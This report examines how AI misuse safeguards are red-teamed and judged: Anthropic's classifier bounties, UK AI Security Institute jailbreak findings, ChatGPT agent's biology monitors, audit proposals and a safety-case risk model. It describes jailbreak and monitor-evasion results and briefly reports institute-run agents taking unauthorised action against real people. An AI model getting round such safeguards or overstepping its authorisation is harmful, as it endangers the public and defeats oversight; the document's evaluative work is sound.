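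Even if the filter had not changed, the contest result would be compatible with that of the bounty, in which nobody found a universal jailbreak in more hours of attack. If universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant average rate per hour of attack, 4,720 hours without one show, with 95% confidence, only that each takes more than about 1,600 hours on average. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for failure-free records, an observer with no prior opinion would put the probability of at least one in the next 3,700 hours at 44%. The real rate was probably not constant, since attackers learn from one another and from their own failures, so a period without a universal jailbreak is even weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

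### The launch of Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic put the classifiers into regular use with a new model, Claude Opus 4. They were part of AI Safety Level 3, the company's stricter protections for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain such weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the protections as a precaution, because the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them.

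These classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, whereas the public contest had been about chemical ones. Before the launch, Anthropic ran another bounty to test the new classifiers, but it used the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 and switched to Opus 4 only at the launch. The change of model may not matter much if the classifiers do most of the blocking, but a more capable model could give a useful answer to a prompt that the older one answered poorly.

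The bounty and other red-teaming revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", for which Anthropic had found fixes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later gave figures for what may be the same system. The paper does not identify it as the one in the launch bounty, but both had the same two-classifier design and guarded Sonnet 3.7. Attackers found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities" in the system the paper describes, defined as attacks that got answers to at least six of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight.

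Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities intact, because building a weapon takes help with many difficult steps over a long time. It did not claim in 2025 that the classifiers would stop every harmful answer. In a companion report on the safeguards, Anthropic singled out universal jailbreaks that extract accurate and comprehensive answers to most questions in a field.

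The classifiers were also only one layer of defence. Anthropic runs slower, more accurate classifiers on past conversations to find what the real-time ones missed, and it aims to strengthen the filter within days or weeks of finding a jailbreak. It also exempts some vetted organisations from certain blocks, so the filter does not cover all traffic equally. A bounty tests little of this because its participants are allowed to keep attacking.

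In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an outside assessment of several developers, AI Lab Watch says Anthropic has "decent evidence" that its safeguards are robust. But it does not consider the published case a full and valid safety case.

### The 2026 successor

In the original design, the output classifier judged Claude's answer without seeing the user's question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer as Claude writes it, along with the conversation that led to it. This made the filter more robust but increased the compute needed to run it by 50%. They then built a two-stage cascade, with a small classifier in front of a larger one.

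The final version, which Cunningham and colleagues call production-grade, starts with an activation probe. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The final score gives the probe a weight of 55% and the classifier 45%. On past attacks, the scores of a probe and a classifier were less correlated than those of two classifiers, so the probe and the classifier could each catch some attacks the other missed. The whole system needs about 3.5% as much computing as the original design.

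Cunningham and colleagues compared the four designs by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that paid attackers found.

| System | Guarded model | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
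| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The production-grade system has the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, and in an estimated 1,736 hours nobody got it to answer all eight questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the counts behind these rates are small. If the system were as vulnerable as the original design, 198,000 attempts would reveal about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as good as the two-stage cascade, they would reveal one or none almost half the time. The table therefore gives moderate evidence that the system improves on the original design and hardly any that it improves on the cascade.

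For the last two systems, Anthropic also changed the test conditions by replacing four of the eight questions, giving participants practice questions with their grading checklists, and raising the maximum reward to $35,000. Better-prepared attackers should find more vulnerabilities, so the rates may somewhat understate how good the newer systems are, unless the new questions were harder to get answered. The production-grade result applies only to the system tested with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probe reads that model's internal states, so the developers would have to train and test a new probe for another model.

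### What a month of shadow deployment measured

Cunningham and colleagues ran the production-grade system in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Per million queries, the probe passed about 55,000 (5.5%) to the second stage, and the complete system flagged 500 (0.05%).

Even if every flag were a false positive, the system would have wrongly flagged no more than 0.05% of that month's traffic. Measuring on real traffic matters because refusal rates on test datasets can be misleading. The researchers had set the first two systems in the table to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, but these systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic.

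The flag rate provides almost no information about recall. Suppose 20 queries in a million seek help with a weapon, and the filter wrongly flags 480 others. The flag rate is 0.050% if the filter catches all 20 and 0.048% if it catches none. Running a stronger classifier on the 99.95% of traffic that the filter passed could help find the queries it missed, but only if that classifier did not miss the same ones.

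Shadow deployment also doesn't show how attackers would respond to the new filter. Users never see its refusals, so they don't try to get around it. This makes measurements of ordinary traffic cleaner, but developers can learn how users react only once the filter is in real use.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which makes the gain look larger than it probably was. The 0.38% was the rise in refusals over an unguarded model, measured on 5,000 conversations with a filter for chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of all queries flagged by a filter with a broader scope. In the researchers' own comparison, the original design refused 0.073%, and the two intermediate designs refused less than the production-grade system. The production-grade system improved on those two mainly by using less compute.

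### What hours without a success can show

The attackers and the rules they worked under determine how much thousands of hours of failed attacks show about a filter's robustness.

Skill can matter more than the number of attempts. In 569,000 attempts, bounty participants found no jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions past the two-stage cascade. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty participants might never have found these, even with more hours. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also tested versions of the classifiers.

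Pay affects who takes part and how hard they try. The first bounty paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of work, which is low for a skilled security specialist. Participants could also collect their reward as soon as their answers reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for a more powerful attack. Sharma and colleagues list this among their study's limitations, and Anthropic later paid a bonus for more detailed answers.

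Unlike real attackers, participants knew the system's design, received feedback on their answers and did not have to fear a ban, which makes a clean result more impressive. But real attackers can keep a jailbreak secret, share it privately and continue after a bounty has closed.

A contest's closing date can decide its result. If Anthropic had planned its public contest for five days instead of seven, it would have reported that nobody passed all eight levels of the same filter. Persistence also helps with a different kind of attack, prompt injection against an agent that operates a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's 2026 results, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1% by then. If the attempts without safeguards had been independent, about eight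 would have been enough to reach 78.6%, so most of the 200 added little.

The number of attempts can also exaggerate how often anyone tested the filter. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026), a study of safeguards for AI agents, tested six hostile web pages, but none led the agent to attempt a forbidden action, so the safeguard had nothing to stop. In the first Constitutional Classifiers bounty, about five out of six prompts in a random sample would have failed even against a model without safety training. For the same sample, the success rate was 14% with safety training alone and 0.5% with the prototype classifiers added. That comparison is better evidence of what the classifiers contributed than the total number of prompts or hours.

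The result also depends on the definition of success. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, a universal jailbreak need not work on every question, but they based their main claim on the fact that no report answered all ten. A report that answered eight would have met the 2026 standard for a high-risk vulnerability, which is six out of eight, and some of the nine reports that answered more than six may have answered that many. Willison, a software developer, was disappointed at the time that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak, because a partial one would also reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic's focus makes sense for a novice who needs help with every step, but someone who is stuck on one step needs only one answer.

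The grading could err in either direction. According to Sharma and colleagues, the most successful reports mostly exploited the grading, and many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied. In the public contest, the automated grader refused to judge about 1% of submissions. Anthropic later did a corrected rerun and found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome.

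The time that successful attackers needed is more informative than the hours without success. Four jailbreaks of the original two-classifier design answered all eight questions, and the attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The only one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. These figures leave out everyone who tried and failed, and one case is weak evidence, but they suggest that the newer filter made attackers work harder. Estimating how much harm that extra work prevents requires further assumptions about who would try and how long they would persist.

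### What single prompts and refusal rates miss

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, gives advice on testing based partly on the company's own experience. It deals mainly with the behaviour of AI models, but its criticisms of common tests apply to filters too. Anthropic points out that when developers call a model safer than its predecessor, they mean that it scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

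Many of these tests stop after one prompt and one answer. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's warning that people extract harmful information through gradual escalation, so a model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's proposed remedy, in which a second AI model plays the user and reacts to each answer. The tested model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point in the conversation.

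Models can fail much more often over several turns than on a single prompt. Researchers at Cisco, which sells security products, found that attacks on Claude models succeeded 2% to 4% of the time with a single prompt and 11% to 16% of the time over several turns. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the rate rose from under 3% to almost 25%. *FIGS* (2026), a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), found only 6% of failures in the first of five replies. Neither study measured a weapons filter, where the size of the effect could be quite different. The people in Anthropic's bounties could hold long conversations and change their approach after each refusal, whereas the 2025 automated test used fixed prompts.

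Anthropic objects to refusal rates because a refusal is not always the right response. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well on a test that counted refusals, but it would not help a person who needed support. In biology and cybersecurity, the company wants models to help with legitimate requests and withhold only the details that would enable harm. It recommends measuring both harmful compliance and needless refusal.

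The work on Constitutional Classifiers measured both, but an average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for a few users. Sharma and colleagues found that the chemical-weapons classifiers increased false positives more noticeably for questions about chemistry than for traffic in general. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did. Even if the rate across all users is 0.05%, a working chemist could be refused often enough for it to be a serious nuisance.

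Anthropic also warns about using AI models as graders. Kumari reports that they can miss harmful information, score longer answers higher, or pass an answer because it contains a warning. The company therefore recommends checking their grades against those of human experts. It also distinguishes tests that observe how a model behaves from tests of whether a measure changed that behaviour. For a filter, the second kind would mean running the same simulated users with the filter on and off, then counting the harmful answers it prevented and the harmless conversations it interrupted.

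## Outside tests of developers' safeguards by the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic organised most of the tests of its classifiers, chose who could take part and decided what to publish. An outside tester can make some of these choices instead. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, does this for several developers. The government created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it has about 100 staff, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

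### Five steps for evaluating a safeguard

In February 2025 the institute published a paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, with a template of questions for developers to answer. The accompanying blog post, the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, presents the five principles as steps:

1. State safeguard requirements. The developer turns a rule such as "users may not use the model for cyberattacks" into a requirement that the safeguards must stop users from doing so. Ideally it also names the attackers it has in mind and the assumptions it is making.
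2. Establish a safeguards plan. The developer describes its system safeguards (which stop people with access from getting harmful behaviour), access safeguards (which keep dangerous people out altogether) and maintenance safeguards (which keep the other two effective over time).
3. Document evidence of sufficiency. This can include red-teaming of single components or the whole system, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks. Third parties should gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
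4. Establish a plan for regular assessment. New jailbreaks can defeat a safeguard that was good enough at launch, so the developer needs to keep testing it.
5. Decide whether the evidence and assessment plan are sufficient. The developer writes a justification, shares it with relevant third parties for criticism and, where possible, publishes a version with sensitive details removed.

The second step is mostly description, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) completes it for an imaginary AI assistant. The first step is harder than it looks because a filter that misses anything cannot literally prevent cyberattacks, so a testable requirement has to specify how much effort or delay counts as prevention. The institute's summary sets no minimum recall or number of hours that a safeguard should withstand attack, and it leaves the final decision to the developer. A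 developer could follow all five steps and still release a weak safeguard, although reviewers who saw the justification could compare the evidence with the claim.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

By December 2025, when the AI Security Institute published its first survey of results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its red team had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. According to the report, these jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information that was almost as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

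The time needed to find jailbreaks has increased, at least for some systems. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier system, but more than seven hours to invent a new jailbreak for the later one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The institute does not name the systems, so readers cannot tell whether one company made both.

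The ratio is less precise than it sounds. Looking up a known attack and trying it takes roughly ten minutes, so part of the gap may mean only that the later system's developer had blocked known attacks. Each time also seems to come from a single search. If jailbreaks turned up at a constant average rate, one discovery after seven hours would be compatible with an average search time anywhere from about two hours to more than 270. A 40-fold gap between two such searches is barely large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

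Only the first attacker has to spend the seven hours. Anyone who obtains the finished jailbreak can use it immediately, until the developer blocks it. However, the institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. It also cautions that even when a model complies with a request, the answer may be inaccurate or a novice may be unable to use it.

Biological misuse is one of the best-defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of the institute's red team, puts the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological requests and ten minutes for other harmful requests. This 30-fold difference is nearly as large as the well-known one between systems. Some malicious requests needed no jailbreak. The institute suggests that protection varies because developers may build a monitor for only one subject, and because subjects with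 few legitimate uses are easier to block without annoying customers.

Protection also varied between developers. Some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, according to Davies, and their developers cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. More capable models are not necessarily better protected. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

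In February 2026 the institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. If software can search for jailbreaks, hours of expert work become a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, and computing time may matter more. In May, News Times (2026), carrying the same article as The Star, reported that the red team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. That is much longer than the ten minutes Davies gave for non-biological requests, but it is unclear from the article whether the attack was universal, so the two times may not be comparable.

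### The biology monitors of ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 shows in more detail what outside testing adds. The agent can browse the web, run programs and read a user's files. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution. It claimed that with these safeguards, users "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes it had identified.

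Besides training the model to refuse, OpenAI added two monitors. A fast topical classifier decides whether content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning monitor (a language model that works through the case before giving a verdict) decides whether the content is too dangerous to show. The monitors run on all of the agent's traffic and check user messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

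| | Topical classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Separate biology from other subjects | Separate dangerous help from other biology |
| Test cases | Resembled live traffic | Chosen to be difficult |
| Source of ground truth | Synthetic labels | Biology experts |
| Recall | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |

The topical classifier's 96% recall is for biology in general. Dangerous requests are a small share of biology requests, and the classifier may miss one disguised as a question about cooking more often than it misses a student's question about cells. The labels were synthetic, so the figure measures agreement with other software, not with biologists.

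The reasoning monitor's test was much harder. It included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version and borderline examples of dual-use biology, meaning work that could be used for either medicine or weapons. The monitor probably catches more than 83.8% of plainly worded dangerous requests, and perhaps less than 83.8% of requests from someone who studies the monitor and adapts. OpenAI did not publish the size of the test set. With 100 harmful cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 76% to 90%, and with 1,000 from about 81% to 86%.

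The two recalls can't be multiplied to show that the monitors together catch 80% of dangerous content, because each figure comes from a different kind of test set. The precision figures can't be applied to live traffic either. If half of the reasoning monitor's test cases were harmful, it wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless ones. That rate would be intolerable for ordinary biology questions, but the test used cases on which experts might hesitate too. OpenAI deliberately accepted lower precision to get higher recall.

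The model's refusals are another layer of protection. The model responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts written by red-teamers with relevant doctorates, and to 96.9% of risky prompts resembling live traffic. If the reasoning monitor missed 16% of the unsafe answers to the red-teamers, about 2% of their prompts would succeed. As with the two protection systems at Sizewell B, this estimate assumes that the layers fail independently, but an attacker looks for a prompt that defeats both.

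### What attackers found before the launch

OpenAI had 16 experienced red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety attack a pre-release version that used early forms of the monitors. They sent in 179 submissions and considered 110 unsafe and the other 69 safe but worth a second look, including 25 needless refusals. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. In each case OpenAI either fixed the problem or concluded on review that its policy allowed the content, but it did not say how many of the 16 were failures.

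FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours on the agent over two weeks. It found three partial vulnerabilities, which let an attacker past some layers of defence but not all. It also noted that the safeguards depended heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and use of tools, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat the whole system. Even so, FAR.AI judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

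The AI Security Institute began with OpenAI's earlier o3 model and an older set of safeguards. Over four rounds of testing, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. Between rounds, OpenAI patched what the institute had found. OpenAI reported that it had patched all seven attacks and would share the updated system with the institute for further testing.

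The system card therefore describes the repairs but no outside retest of the finished version. The institute probably attacked some of the earlier patches in later rounds. OpenAI did not publish the number of attacks found in each round, which would have helped readers judge how many remained. Finding no new attacks in a fourth round would be encouraging, while finding three would suggest that there were more to find. Even a retest confirming that the system blocks a known attack would not show that it would stop a different one.

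OpenAI acknowledged that people might discover new universal jailbreaks after the launch. It considered the risk low enough because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, it could ban users who sought dangerous content, and it expected to learn of public jailbreaks through a bug bounty and other reports. If an attacker kept a jailbreak private, OpenAI would have to notice it in its own traffic.

To test the bans, OpenAI sent the red-teamers' traffic through its enforcement process for two days. Every active red-teamer ended up in the queue for high-risk human review, and staff banned the accounts. But people who attack a system all day are easier to notice than someone who asks one suspicious question a week.

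Another trial tested novices, who were contractors with scientific training outside biology. They took hour-long quizzes on producing abrin, a plant toxin, or anthrax, some with ChatGPT agent and some with only search engines and similar resources. On abrin, those with the agent averaged 50.5% and those without it 44.7%. On anthrax, the averages were 36.9% and 37.8%. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect (0.6 standard deviations). The results make an effect that large unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible. OpenAI also cited the trial as evidence that users were unlikely to gain much by collecting harmless-looking pieces of information over several sessions. An hour-long quiz is weak evidence for that, especially since OpenAI expected real attackers to need weeks or months.

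### What outside testers need from a developer

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* lists four conditions for effective outside scrutiny: sufficient access, independence, expertise and resources. The tests of ChatGPT agent show how much each can affect a result.

Inside information helps testers find weaknesses in a developer's safeguards faster, because they spend less time guessing why an attempt failed. OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute its policy text and the reasoning monitor's chains of thought, the written steps leading to its verdicts. Ordinary attackers, who would not have these, would probably have needed longer to find the same seven attacks. But OpenAI also supplied the biological queries used in the tests, so the institute could have missed weaknesses that appear only with other queries.

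The time testers spend matters most when they fail to find a bypass. FAR.AI spent 40 hours without finding a complete one. If those hours were typical and bypasses turn up at a constant rate, we can be 95% confident only that finding one takes more than about 13 hours on average. The institute's experts needed little more than half of those 13 hours to bypass the harder of the two systems in its comparison.

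Testers also need the configuration that customers will use, which can change during testing. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, was testing the agent's abilities when its behaviour apparently changed. The agent began to answer after a single short step instead of a long chain of searches and calculations, and its scores on some tests fell below those of o3. A similar change in a safeguard could make a test too lenient or too harsh. The institute tested prototypes, so its findings apply to the launched product only to the extent that the two were alike.

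Finally, testers need to be free to publish. The public account of the seven attacks appears in OpenAI's own system card. The institute's Trends Report gives the time safeguards lasted but omits the names of the systems, so customers cannot use it to choose the better-protected product. There are good reasons to keep the details of an attack secret, but naming a system and the hours its safeguards lasted would help attackers far less.

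On its blog, the AI Security Institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". If a company can withdraw its cooperation, the institute has a reason to be tactful, whether or not it has acted on it. This dependence weakens favourable results as evidence more than unfavourable ones, because a working jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, whoever arranged the test. When testers find nothing, readers need to know whether the developer restricted the time, the questions or the version tested.

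Developers also have good reason to be cautious. During a routine test of hacking abilities in 2026, AI agents run by the institute took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and in October described changes to the security of its tests. Testers also need strong safeguards when they receive a dangerous system or one with its safeguards switched off.

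Developers can also give outsiders only partial access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes several such arrangements. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to two OpenAI models' chains of thought for a limited time and at a limited rate. METR, another evaluator, reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing an open-weight model without testing the model itself. Such a review can reveal a badly designed test but cannot show whether the safeguard works.

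### A common format for results

Even well-run tests are hard to compare if each company reports different things. A report from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, proposes a remedy for biological safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations to developers:

1. Report performance on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, together with false-positive rates on harmless prompts.
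2. Use a standard format to report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do.
3. Assess each major deployment configuration separately, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms or for different customers.
4. Specify how the requirements become stricter as a model gives more help with biology, even within one capability tier.
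5. Report how the company reassesses and updates its safeguards after new findings.
6. Introduce trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable.
7. Add other forms of oversight if such a programme relaxes the model's restrictions.

If OpenAI had followed the first two recommendations, its system card would have included a false-positive rate for harmless biology questions and some measure of the effort behind each of the seven attacks. The third would address the unevenness the institute found by preventing a company from presenting its best-protected product as typical of the rest. The card already described a repair process and plans for a trusted-access programme.

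Once developers know a shared benchmark, they can tune their safeguards to it, and a public collection of dangerous biology questions could itself do harm. The other recommendations partly offset these weaknesses. An independent party would probably have to keep the questions private and replace them regularly. Reporting how much effort a bypass takes alongside the results would help to account for attackers who adapt.

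The GovAI report acknowledges that current evaluations focus on model-level safeguards and neglect parts of the wider system, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine results from all the layers and indicate which kinds of attacker a deployment could withstand. The framework for these levels is preliminary, so companies could not yet use it to certify a product.

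### Auditors who can read the logs

Much of the missing evidence about real use is in records that outsiders rarely see. Gomez and colleagues propose that AI companies set up internal audit teams, as banks and listed companies commonly do. These teams examine a company's controls and report directly to its board. They should in principle have access to whatever they need, including production logs, incident records and the staff who respond to alerts.

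With these records, auditors can check whether a safeguard works in practice as documented. They can see if the logs capture the relevant conversations, if a monitor's alerts give reviewers enough information to act on, and if the response team can contain an incident. For ChatGPT agent, an auditor could have traced each of the seven attacks from the institute's report to its patch, checked that the patch had reached the live system, and looked for a record that someone had retried the attack.

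Auditors who see only policies and system documents can judge whether a control is well designed, but not whether it works. Gomez and colleagues mention audits connected with the Boeing 737 MAX, in which inspectors found that people systematically failed to follow documented procedures. Similarly, a company could require staff to review every serious alert within a day but be three weeks behind on reviews.

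Logs don't reliably reveal the harmful conversations a monitor missed, because if the monitor classified a conversation as harmless, the log will probably record it as harmless too. Gomez and colleagues note that auditing the systems around a model can show whether the company would detect and contain a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

Outsiders may doubt that a company's own employees can audit its safeguards independently, especially if those employees recently helped to build them. An outside firm looks more independent, but it would have to receive highly sensitive material and might also hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. The most sensitive records can then stay with internal staff, although the specialists must rely on what those staff tell them.

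Companies typically audit their high-risk areas once a year, which may also be too slow, because a developer could replace both the model and its filter within a year. Gomez and colleagues suggest quicker, six-to-eight-week reviews after an incident or a major change, and continuous automated checks of systems such as logging. At the end of 2025, they found little evidence that outside assurance of AI developers extended beyond narrow technical tests and security certificates to the companies' wider organisational controls.

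## A worked safety case that turns red-team effort into a risk estimate

An outside tester can report that a company's safeguards withstood attack for seven hours, and an auditor can confirm that the company patches weaknesses promptly. But to decide whether to release the model, someone must still estimate how much harm would get past the safeguards and judge whether that amount is acceptable. A safety case is the written argument that leads from the test results to the release decision.

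### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and offshore installations. The British Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". Google DeepMind quotes this definition in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) and aims to build safety cases for models that people could misuse.

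*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) explains a common format for safety cases. The writer starts with a claim too broad to test, such as "this system poses no unacceptable cyber risk", and breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. A writer who divides a danger into parts must also argue that no part is missing, and one who replaces a claim about the world with a claim about a test must argue that the test is representative. The writer also lists defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

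In the simplest safety case, the developer argues that a model cannot do the harmful thing even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues wrote one for cyberattacks. Once a model can help an attacker, the developer has to argue instead that the safeguards keep the risk low, which requires evidence about filters and monitors.

### An imaginary company and its claim

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum, Kirk and colleagues, May 2025) makes this second kind of argument for an imaginary company. It follows the AI Security Institute's five steps for evaluating safeguards, and several of its authors worked at the institute.

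The company sells access to an AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm by one particular route. A novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and an attempt at causing this harm means more than two weeks of work. The company claims that, with safeguards, the assistant adds less expected harm than a threshold T, which might be in deaths or dollars a year. To set T, the company has to turn a phrase such as "low risk" into a number.

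The company trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers on inputs and outputs, checks customers' identities and bans suspicious accounts. It pays for reports of jailbreaks, and it buys jailbreaks on the black market if they become cheap enough for a novice to buy. Every 24 hours, it retrains the assistant and the classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks.

The company supports the main claim by arguing that no other route could push the risk above T, that the risk on this route will stay below T if staff maintain the safeguards and follow the procedures, and that staff will do both.

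### Measuring the effort of evasion

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers the route to harm. They keep it from the team building the safeguards so that nobody can tune the safeguards to it. Red-teamers then try to get answers to the requests, in any wording and any order. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded assistant's answer).

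For each red-teamer, the company plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent. The curve's shape matters as well as the total. With a universal jailbreak, the first request might take 100 hours to fulfill, and each of the next fifty might take a few minutes. If patches keep breaking the jailbreak, the red-teamer has to spend more hours after every few requests.

The company tests account bans separately, because red-teamers who were constantly banned would have little time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the company tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their hours. To set the penalty, a second red team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks. Some ways to do this are illegal, so experts have to estimate how long these would take instead of testing them.

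During the test, the company patches after every three successes as well as daily. With daily patches alone, a red-teamer with a new jailbreak could work through the whole set of requests before the next update, but experts in the imaginary case judge that a real novice could use at most three answers a day.

The red-teamers should be better at evasion than the novices they represent, so that the risk estimate is cautious. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying them large sums for success and excluding anyone who owns shares in the company, since they would gain from a release. They also recommend giving red-teamers access to everything a novice could find, including jailbreaks on social media and black markets.

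### From effort to deterred misuse

Next, the company needs to know how many people that much effort would stop. It uses an uplift model, which compares the harm expected if the assistant did not exist with the harm expected if people can use the guarded version. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds. In each case, the expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, and D is the average damage from a successful attempt. The function p(t) is the chance of success after working for time t, and f(t) is the distribution of how long people are willing to work. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across everyone who tries.

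Experts estimate p(t) for a world without the assistant. For the unguarded assistant, they also use tests of its dangerous abilities. The company then obtains the curve for the guarded assistant by adding the time spent on evasion:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

In this equation, r is the number of requests, Q is the number a person makes per day, and E(r) is the time needed to evade the safeguards for all r requests. Suppose someone makes three requests a day and needs 90 answers. With an unguarded assistant, this takes 30 days. If evasion takes another 60 days, the person's chance of success on day 90 is the same as it would have been on day 30 without safeguards. Someone willing to work for only 45 days would stop before getting all 90 answers.

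Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They acknowledge that some are false but believe all can be made conservative. One is that safeguards affect risk only by taking up attackers' time, so the model overestimates the risk if fear of arrest also deters people. The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, and would underestimate the risk if news of a working jailbreak attracted more attackers.

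### An example with invented numbers

A simpler version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how the calculation works. Suppose 500 people a year would attempt some serious attack, and an unguarded assistant raises each person's chance of success by 0.5 percentage points. The assistant then adds 500 × 0.005 = 2.5 expected successes a year.

Suppose the safeguards make 80% of these people give up on the assistant. Those who give up may still attempt the attack without it, but the assistant no longer adds to their chances. The other 100 people persist and get the full benefit, so the assistant adds 0.5 expected successes. If the company has set its threshold at one, it can release the model.

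Then somebody shares a bypass online. Now only 10% of attackers give up, 450 get the full benefit, and the figure returns to 2.25. The model and the attackers' intentions haven't changed, but the safeguards now remove only a tenth of the added risk.

No red team can measure the 80% directly, because it depends on how long attackers are willing to keep trying as well as on how long evasion takes. Suppose evasion takes 100 hours, and the time attackers will spend on it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 62 hours. About 20% would then persist for the full 100 hours, and about 80% would give up sooner. The table shows how the result of 0.5 changes when one input is halved or doubled.

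| Input | Starting value | Main source | Result if halved | Result if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours needed to evade the safeguards | 100 | Red-team measurement | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Average hours attackers will spend | 62 | Expert judgement | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Attackers per year | 500 | Expert judgement | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Added chance of success | 0.5 points | Ability tests and expert judgement | 0.25 | 1.0 |

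The result depends most on how many hours evasion takes and how many hours people will spend on it, and only the ratio of the two matters. A company that doubles the hours needed gains nothing if attackers turn out to be twice as persistent as its experts thought. To express the result as harm, the company would multiply it by the average damage from a successful evasion, which is also largely a matter of judgement.

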